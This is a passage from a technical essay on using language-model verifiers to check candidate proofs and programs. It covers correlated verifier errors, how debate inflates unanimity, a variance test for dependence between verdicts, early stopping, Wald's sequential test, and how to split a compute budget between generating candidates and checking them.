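A second verifier adds more when it refutes invalid candidates that the first one misses. Suppose each of two verifiers never refutes a fifth of invalid candidates and refutes each of the rest in 37.5% of runs. The first verifier runs five times and the second runs four times. The first-refutation rule then catches 79% of invalid candidates if both verifiers miss the same fifth, the same as nine runs of one verifier, and 94% if the two fifths don't overlap.

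When a single refutation is enough to reject a candidate, two verifiers that raise different false alarms reject more valid candidates than two that raise the same ones. If each verifier always refutes a particular 10% of valid candidates, the pair rejects 10% when both refute the same candidates and 20% when the two groups don't overlap. An ideal second verifier would therefore catch errors that the first misses without adding new false alarms.

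This overlap can be measured using the Nemotron audit. On its own, the version fine-tuned on written examples (SFT) accepted 8 invalid proofs and 38 valid ones when acceptance required full scores in all eight of its judgments. The table shows how many of these each of the other two versions would have vetoed with eight judgments of its own. The counts of valid proofs follow from the published error rates.

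| Verifier added to SFT | Invalid proofs vetoed, out of 8 | Valid proofs vetoed, out of 38 |
|---|---|---|
| Trained by reinforcement learning (RL) | 6 | 15 |
| General release (GA) | 2 | 8 |

Across the audit, RL accepted 12% of invalid proofs and GA accepted 32%. If their errors had been unrelated to SFT's, RL would have accepted one of the eight invalid proofs that SFT accepted, and GA two or three. RL actually accepted two and GA six. RL's errors overlapped with SFT's little more than chance would predict, while GA missed mostly the same proofs as SFT. Eight proofs are too few for a precise estimate, but they show that two versions of one base model can catch different errors after different training.

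RL's vetoes still removed two and a half valid proofs for every invalid one. That was acceptable because the search could revise rejected proofs, but it would be a bad ratio for a system with only one attempt.

A disagreement between models doesn't always prove that diversity helped. *VIVA LA VIDA* (Xu, Zheng and Han, 2026) describes a system that searched for a proof on an open problem about error-correcting codes. It submitted 12 finished attempts to GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and accepted an attempt only if all three approved it. Gemini approved three purported solutions that GPT rejected. If Gemini had been the only verifier, the system would have announced a solution three times.

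No expert checked whether GPT was right about those three proofs. The test also included no comparison with repeated runs of Gemini alone, so a second Gemini run might have rejected them too. Gemini wrote 10 of the 12 attempts, so at least one of the three proofs it approved was its own. A different model may have helped simply because it wasn't grading its own proofs.

The same system shows how a technical fault can look like a perfectly consistent false alarm. In 10 of the 12 cases, Claude's review failed or came back unreadable, which the software recorded as a rejection. The system couldn't have accepted those 10 attempts even if the proofs had been correct, and its output didn't reveal the problem. Xu and colleagues recommend recording missing verdicts separately from rejections and reporting them as errors.

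### What a round of debate removes

Some systems let verifiers read each other's verdicts and reconsider, which makes the verdicts depend on each other by design. In *Unanimity Without Persuasion*, Shu (2026) had seven models from seven providers judge computer programs, first separately and then in three rounds of debate. In each round, every judge saw the others' latest verdicts and excerpts from their reasoning.

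After one round of debate, the share of programs with a unanimous verdict rose from 39.5% to 95.2%, but the majority's accuracy rose only from 91.8% to 92.4%. Before the debate, the majority was wrong about 24 programs, and at least one judge had dissented on 16 of them. Afterward, it was wrong about 22, and the judges were unanimous on all of them. A rule that looks for a single refutation, or a person who reviews split votes, would have found nothing to act on in those 22 cases.

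The judges' arguments explain only a small part of the rise in unanimity in the full debate. Asking the judges to recheck carefully without seeing other verdicts, as Shu did, produced about 80% of that rise. Showing them the verdicts without the reasoning produced 91.5%. Adding the reasoning increased unanimity by another 4.3 percentage points (95% confidence interval 0.7 to 8.1). Judges that changed their verdict nearly always moved towards the majority they had seen, and most did so even when the displayed verdicts were random.

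These percentages probably don't carry over exactly to other settings. The study is a preprint by a single author and deals mainly with code. It began with 600 programs but could follow only 291 through all the rounds, because at least one judge gave an unreadable response on each of the others. The programs that dropped out were much more likely to have split the judges 4 to 3, so the remaining ones were easier than average. In a smaller test on 141 MATH-500 candidates, unanimity rose similarly, from 73.8% to 97.2% in one round. A system that uses both debate and independent refutations should at least record each judge's verdict before the debate starts.

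### A simple test for dependence

A developer can use the same labelled verdicts to choose a threshold and to detect dependence between verdicts. To detect dependence, the developer compares how much the number of refutations varies between candidates with how much it would vary by chance.

1. Run the verifier n times on each of a batch of candidates known to be invalid, and count the refutations for each candidate.
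2. Calculate d, the overall share of verdicts that are refutations. If the verdicts are independent and all errors are equally easy to find, the counts follow the binomial distribution, with variance n·d·(1 − d).
3. Divide the observed variance of the counts by this figure. A ratio near 1 is consistent with independence, and a clearly larger one shows dependence.
4. Do the same for valid candidates, with f in place of d.

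The variance in refutation counts must be computed separately for valid and invalid candidates. The two groups receive different numbers of refutations even when verdicts are independent, so mixing them would inflate the variance.

The next table shows what the counts would be per 100 candidates in each group for the two examples that opened this discussion.

| Refutations among nine | Invalid, independent | Invalid, a fifth undetectable | Valid, independent | Valid, same tenth always refuted |
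|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 21 | 39 | 90 |
| 1 | 16 | 6 | 39 | 0 |
| 2 | 27 | 15 | 17 | 0 |
| 3 | 27 | 21 | 4 | 0 |
| 4 | 17 | 19 | 1 | 0 |
| 5 to 8 | 10 | 17 | 0 | 0 |
| 9 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 |

For the invalid candidates, the binomial variance is 9 × 0.3 × 0.7 = 1.89, but the blind spot raises the actual variance to 3.51, a ratio of 1.86. With 100 candidates, chance alone would rarely push the ratio above about 1.3. For the valid candidates, the ratio is 9, the highest possible with nine verdicts, because every run repeats the first run's verdict. Subtracting 1 from the ratio and dividing by n − 1, or 8, gives the correlation ρ, which is 0.11 for the invalid candidates and 1 for the valid ones.

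The test can't distinguish a blind spot from an error that is very hard to find. A verifier that catches an error in 5% of runs has a 63% chance of missing it nine times in a row. Telling the two apart takes many more runs on the candidates that no run has refuted. Han also advises testing the verifier on errors made by the model whose work it will later judge, since it may do well on other errors and still miss the ones that model tends to make.

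Shared errors between two verifiers can be detected by comparing the number of invalid candidates that both accept with the number expected from their separate false-accept rates. If each accepts 20% of 100 invalid candidates and their errors are unrelated, both should accept about four of the same candidates. If they accept the same 18, the second verifier adds very little.

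## Dividing a fixed budget of computation

When repeated runs miss the same errors, another short check may be a poor use of computation. The same tokens could go toward one longer check or a new candidate, and stopping checks early leaves more tokens for either.

### One long check or many short ones

Two studies seem to disagree about whether long checks are worth the extra computation. Pandit and colleagues had gpt-oss-20B mark every step of the solutions in *Hard2Verify* as correct or incorrect, at low, medium and high reasoning effort. From low to high effort, its balanced F1 on steps rose from 59.7 to 70.9, and that of the larger gpt-oss-120B rose from 61.5 to 74.6. To try to match the high-effort result with many low-effort runs, the team sampled 32 low-effort judgments of each solution and combined random draws of 4 to 16, but the score hardly changed.

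Huang and colleagues found that, on GPT-5-mini, parallel checks improved balanced F1 more per token than longer reasoning did. They could not make the same comparison on their Qwen models, whose reasoning length was not adjustable.

Pandit and colleagues combined their parallel runs by taking a majority vote on each step, while Huang and colleagues rejected a proof at the first refutation from any run. Huang and colleagues also tried majority voting, which was nearly useless in both studies. Only Huang and colleagues tested rejection at the first refutation.

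The low-effort score also shows why majority voting could help little. With a balanced F1 of 59.7, the verifier either flagged fewer than half of the incorrect steps or passed fewer than 74% of the correct ones, and the latter would be unusual for a weak verifier. Majority voting can't raise a detection rate that is below one half. If the verifier flagged 44% of incorrect steps and its runs were independent, a majority of 15 would flag only 32%. The score stayed flat instead of falling, which suggests that the runs mostly gave the same verdicts.

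The voting rule explains most of the conflict, but the tasks also differ. Pandit and colleagues count every step that rests on an earlier mistake as incorrect, so a verifier must follow an error's consequences through the solution to score well. They suggest that this work is naturally sequential and benefits from more thought about each step. Rejecting a whole proof requires only one error, which several quick searches may be enough to find.

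Suppose a long check uses as much computation as four short ones, and the budget covers eight short checks by the earlier example verifier, which refutes 30% of invalid candidates and 10% of valid ones. Rejecting a candidate when at least two of the eight checks refute it catches 74% of invalid candidates and rejects 19% of valid ones. Two long checks with the same false-alarm rate also reject 19% of valid candidates if one refutation is enough. To catch more invalid candidates than the short checks do, each long check has to detect about 50% of them, compared with 30% for a short check. The long check needs less of an improvement if the short checks tend to miss the same errors.

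A developer can also spend the money on a better verifier. Huang and colleagues measured each method's cost per proof, counting an input token as one eighth of an output token to reflect their relative prices.

| Verifier and method | Balanced F1 | Tokens | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini, one check | 0.78 | 2,976 | $0.0060 |
| GPT-5-mini, progressive form | 0.85 | 7,147 | $0.0143 |
| GPT-5-mini, twelve checks | 0.87 | 35,676 | $0.0714 |
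| Qwen3-30B-A3B, one check | 0.52 | 3,089 | $0.0013 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, progressive form | 0.79 | 11,680 | $0.0049 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, twelve checks | 0.77 | 40,667 | $0.0175 |

One check by GPT-5-mini did about as well as twelve by Qwen3-30B-A3B and cost a third as much. The progressive form made Qwen3-30B-A3B competitive again, at slightly less than the cost of one GPT-5-mini check.

Huang and colleagues also argue that parallel checks are faster than long reasoning. This is plausible for a single proof on idle hardware, where the checks can run at the same time, but a busy server gets no such speedup. Their timings, averaged over many proofs at a fixed level of concurrency, rose from 6 seconds for one check to 79 seconds for twelve.

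### How many checks early stopping saves

Under the first-refutation rule, check number k takes place only if the first k − 1 checks all passed. For an invalid candidate this has probability (1 − d)ᵏ⁻¹, where d is the detection rate. Adding these probabilities for all n possible checks gives the average number that actually run:

1 + (1 − d) + (1 − d)² + … + (1 − d)ⁿ⁻¹ = [1 − (1 − d)ⁿ] / d.

For valid candidates, the false-alarm rate f replaces d. With d = 0.3, f = 0.1 and at most nine checks, an invalid candidate takes 3.2 checks on average and a valid one takes 6.1. Other thresholds also allow early stopping, but they save less.

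| Rule, at most nine checks | Invalid candidate | Valid candidate | Average if 10% are valid |
|---|---|---|---|
| First refutation | 3.2 | 6.1 | 3.5 |
| Two refutations | 5.8 | 7.9 | 6.0 |
| Majority | 6.9 | 5.6 | 6.7 |

Stopping at the first refutation saves the most verdicts when most candidates are bad. In the earlier search example, a system that always completed all nine checks needed 120 verdicts for each proof it accepted. Stopping at the first refutation would reduce that to about 47 without changing any decisions.

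These figures assume independent verdicts. If a fifth of invalid candidates contain errors that no check finds, each of those candidates takes all nine checks. The average for invalid candidates then rises from 3.2 checks to 3.9, even though the overall detection rate per check is still 30%.

Running checks one after another is slow, so a developer may prefer to run them in batches. With batches of three, the average over all candidates rises from 3.5 checks to 4.6, but no candidate needs more than three batches.

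Large batches can waste computation. Moshkov and colleagues ran their olympiad system in rounds of several hundred proofs and let each round finish even if a proof had already been accepted. The system had its submitted proof of Problem 1 after generating 5.6 million tokens, but it had used 218 million by the end of the round. Across the four problems that received full marks, reaching the submitted proofs took 289 million of the 1,020 million tokens used. Some of the remaining tokens were useful, because other versions of the model could still supply competing finalists.

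The single-model version used extra checks to rank its rejected proofs. It stopped checking a proof only after eight verdicts below full score or 64 checks. If the verifier refutes a proof in 30% of runs, it takes about 27 checks to reach eight refutations but only about three to reach the first.

This stopping rule gives more checks to the proofs most likely to be worth repairing, so the ranking is most precise among them. The verifier refutes a hopeless proof eight times within eight or nine checks, while a proof it refutes in fewer than an eighth of runs usually gets all 64. The mean score is slightly too low for proofs whose checking stops early, because their last verdict is always a refutation. If the eighth refutation comes at check 16, the raw share of refutations is 8/16, but 7/15 is a better estimate of the refutation rate.

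### Wald's sequential test

Stopping a vote once the remaining verdicts can't change the result never changes the decision. Stopping earlier, once the evidence is strong enough, saves more computation, but the stopping rule needs to be chosen carefully. For example, a developer who plans a majority vote of nine but accepts as soon as passes outnumber failures will accept any candidate that passes its first check.

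In the 1940s, the statistician Abraham Wald worked out a safe way to stop collecting verdicts early, called the sequential probability ratio test. The likelihood ratio starts at 1 and is updated after each verdict. The test rejects the candidate if the ratio rises to an upper limit, accepts it if the ratio falls to a lower limit, and otherwise continues to another verdict.

The limits depend on the error rates the developer will tolerate. If α is the permitted false-reject rate and β the permitted false-accept rate, the upper limit is approximately (1 − β)/α and the lower limit β/(1 − α). With both rates at 10%, the limits are 9 and 1/9. For the example verifier, a refutation multiplies the ratio by 3 and a pass by 0.78. Two refutations in a row therefore reject the candidate, and nine passes in a row accept it. With one refutation among the verdicts, acceptance takes fourteen passes.

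On average, this test takes about 14 verdicts for an invalid candidate and 17 for a valid one. A rule with a fixed number of verdicts needs 25, rejecting at five or more refutations, to keep both error rates below 10%. Wald and Jacob Wolfowitz later proved that no other test with error rates at least as low needs fewer verdicts on average for either kind of candidate. The proof assumes independent verdicts with known d and f.

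If false alarms never happen, as in Rabin's primality test, a single refutation is enough to reject a claim, wherever the upper limit is set. The only choice left is how many passes to require for acceptance. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, propose a protocol of this form for a person who questions a model about one of its claims. The person rejects the claim if it fails any check. Each passed check multiplies an evidence score by 1/q, where q is an upper bound on the chance that a false claim passes. The person accepts the claim when the score reaches 1/δ, and rejects it if the allowed number of checks runs out first. The chance of accepting a false claim is then at most δ, however the model adapts its answers.

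One check that fits the protocol tests whether a matrix C is the product of A and B. The reviewer picks a random vector of zeros and ones, multiplies it by B and then by A, and compares the result with C times the vector. If C is wrong, the results differ at least half the time, so q = 1/2 and each pass doubles the score. For δ = 5%, the score must reach 20, which takes five passes.

The protocol allows for mistakes by the human reviewer. If the reviewer does each check correctly at least 90% of the time, q rises to 1 − 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.55, and acceptance takes six passes. A correct claim can then fail through a mistake on any of the six checks, so its guaranteed chance of acceptance is only 0.9⁶, or about 53%, even if the model always answers adequately.

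With a language model as the verifier, q would be 1 − d. Nine passes at d = 0.3 raise the score to almost 25, so the first-refutation rule with nine checks would be this protocol with δ = 5%. But the guarantee fails if the verifier has blind spots, because q must hold for every false claim.

### Searching until something passes

A stopping rule limits the chance of accepting any one invalid candidate, but the chance of accepting at least one grows as the system generates more of them. Under the first-refutation rule with nine checks, the example verifier passes 4% of invalid candidates. If a problem is too hard for the system and it writes 50 invalid proofs, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.96⁵⁰, or 0.87.

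The same thing happens when some candidates are valid. Let s be the chance that a candidate is accepted, and a the chance that it is both accepted and valid. A system that generates N candidates and submits one at random from those it accepts is right with probability

(a/s) · [1 − (1 − s)ᴺ].

The first factor, the share of accepted candidates that are valid, stays the same as the search continues. The second, the chance that at least one candidate is accepted, approaches 1. The table assumes that 10% of candidates are valid.

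| Candidates | At least one is valid | System submits a valid one | System submits an invalid one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 4% | 4% |
| 10 | 65% | 28% | 26% |
| 50 | 99% | 51% | 47% |
| 200 | over 99.9% | 52% | 48% |

Going from 50 candidates to 200 adds almost nothing, because with 50 the system already nearly always has something to submit. Citing 2024 work by Stroebl and colleagues, Iyengar (2026) reports in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* that wrong programs that pass unit tests limit the accuracy of repeated sampling. Stroebl and colleagues also found that the best number of attempts is often small.

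They also found that stronger models' wrong programs pass the tests more often. Iyengar confirmed this on HumanEval, a collection of programming problems, using a larger set of tests to decide which programs were correct. The original tests accepted 1.5% of wrong programs by the small model Vicuna-7B and 31% of those by GPT-4o. A false-accept rate measured on an older model can therefore be far too low for a newer one.

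Real problems also vary in difficulty, which makes long searches worse than the table suggests. On Iyengar's sample from the MATH benchmark, Llama-3-8B-Instruct's attempts are correct 27% of the time on average. If all problems were equally hard, ten attempts would include at least one correct answer on 96% of them. The actual figure is 61%, because the model almost never solves 44 of the 128 problems. Searches tend to run longest on problems where there is little to find except false accepts.

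One remedy is to require each proof to pass more checks when the search is longer. Keeping the chance of accepting any of 50 invalid proofs below 5% requires each to have less than a 0.1% chance of passing, which takes 20 checks at d = 0.3. Doubling the number of candidates requires about two more checks. But only 12% of valid proofs would pass all 20 checks, so the search must also be long enough to produce many valid ones.

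The best number of passes therefore depends on the budget. In the next table, writing a candidate takes as much computation as one check, checking stops at the first refutation, and the search ends when a candidate passes.

| Passes required | Success with 60 calls | Success with 600 calls |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 19% | 19% |
| 8 | 34% | 45% |
| 17 | 19% | 80% |

*Approximate chance of submitting a valid candidate if 10% of candidates are valid and verdicts are independent.*

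With ten times the budget, the best number of required passes rises from 8 to 17. This stricter rule raises the average number of checks per candidate only from 3.4 to 3.8, because most invalid candidates fail early and only those that keep passing receive the extra checks. The 80% success rate assumes there are no blind spots. With the blind spot described earlier, which covers a fifth of invalid candidates, no budget could raise success above 36%.

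### More candidates or more verdicts

Returning the most common answer works better with more candidates even without a verifier, so a verifier has to improve results more than spending the same computation on extra candidates would. Montgomery and colleagues compared these two uses of computation on AIME 2025, using a 32-billion-parameter DeepSeek model to write solutions and Heimdall, a verifier trained from the same model, to check them.

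Writing 32 solutions took 2.0 × 10¹⁶ arithmetic operations, and checking each of them once with Heimdall took another 3.1 × 10¹⁶. One verdict therefore took about as much computation as writing one and a half new solutions. The alternative was a small scoring model, which reads a solution once and returns a number without writing any reasoning. Scoring all 32 solutions this way took 2% of the computation used to write them.

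Submitting the solution that the scoring model rated highest was right 60.8% of the time, compared with 66.6% for submitting the most common answer. Combining the model's scores with the number of solutions that agreed on each answer raised accuracy to 69.1%. At equal running time, this combination beat Heimdall by up to 15.3 percentage points. Heimdall did better only at larger budgets, once further solutions added little accuracy, and its best setting was two verdicts per solution.

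This result favors candidates over verdicts, but it doesn't carry over to written proofs, which have no matching answers to count.

Iyengar argues that no fixed split of the budget works everywhere and proposes *SPLIT*, a planner that uses a small trial to choose one. A developer collects sample answers to some typical problems, labels each answer as correct or incorrect, and records the verifier's verdicts. The planner estimates how much difficulty varies between problems and how strongly the verdicts correlate with one another. It then predicts the success of each possible split and picks the best.

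In one test, a system divided its budget between generating new answers and calling model judges. Each call went to one of eight judges chosen at random, and the majority verdict decided. The table shows how many percentage points each method fell short of the best split in hindsight, averaged over budgets.

| Method | MATH-500 | GPQA |
|---|---|---|
| One judge call per answer | 0.10 | 2.58 |
| Nine judge calls per answer | 1.69 | 3.84 |
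| Formula adapted from Singhi and colleagues (2025) | 0.05 | 1.20 |
| SPLIT, averaging over the trial's own answers | 0.06 | 0.02 |

Extra judge calls did not help on MATH-500 because a third of the wrong answers passed at least six of the eight judges. Going from one call to a majority vote of nine raised the acceptance rate of wrong answers from 50.7% to 53.4%, and that of correct answers from 93.1% to 95.5%. On GPQA, the same change reduced the acceptance rate of wrong answers by a quarter and, with 64 answers per question, raised the share of questions answered correctly by 4.8 percentage points.

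Iyengar derives a condition from this. With a large supply of candidates, additional verdicts make accepted ones less reliable if they multiply the acceptance rate of invalid candidates by a larger factor than that of valid ones. On MATH-500 the factors were 1.05 for invalid candidates and 1.03 for valid ones. The same condition applies to the first-refutation rule, where both factors are below 1. For example, if nine checks pass 60% as many invalid candidates as one check but only 40% as many valid ones, the extra eight checks make accepted candidates less reliable.

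How strict the verifier should be also depends on the number of attempts. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software repairs, a coding agent fixed 32.5% of the issues when it made one attempt and submitted it unchecked. Checking that attempt with a model verifier first lowered the figure to 25.1%, because the verifier rejected some correct repairs and the agent had no others to submit. The planner used no verifier for one attempt, a lenient threshold for two, and a stricter one for four or more.

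Iyengar also tested stopping at the first accepted program on programming-contest problems. This gave nearly the same success rate with 5% to 25% less computation. Using the saved computation on problems still unsolved raised success by about 0.6 percentage points. Stopping early loses nothing here because the system would otherwise pick at random among accepted programs. If it ranked them by score instead, further candidates could still improve the choice.

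The planner's advantage is sometimes small. With real tests on the contest problems, it beat always using the strongest model by 0.3 percentage points, which could be due to chance. Its clearest benefit is avoiding large mistakes. On MATH, always using the strongest model lost about 12 points on average, because small budgets did not cover even one sample from it.

If generating more candidates is the better use of computation, it matters which model writes them. Moshkov and colleagues started with 128 first-round proofs per problem from the version of Nemotron trained by reinforcement learning. Adding another 128 from the same version raised the jury's total for the best-ranked proofs from 135 points to 139. Using about the same number of tokens to generate 64 proofs from the fine-tuned version raised it to 159, because that version solved problems the other could not.

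A second model helps much less if it fails on the same problems. On MATH, the success rates of Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Gemma-7B on individual problems were correlated at 0.80. If their failures had been unrelated, mixing the two would have added about 5 percentage points, but Iyengar measured a gain of only 1.6.
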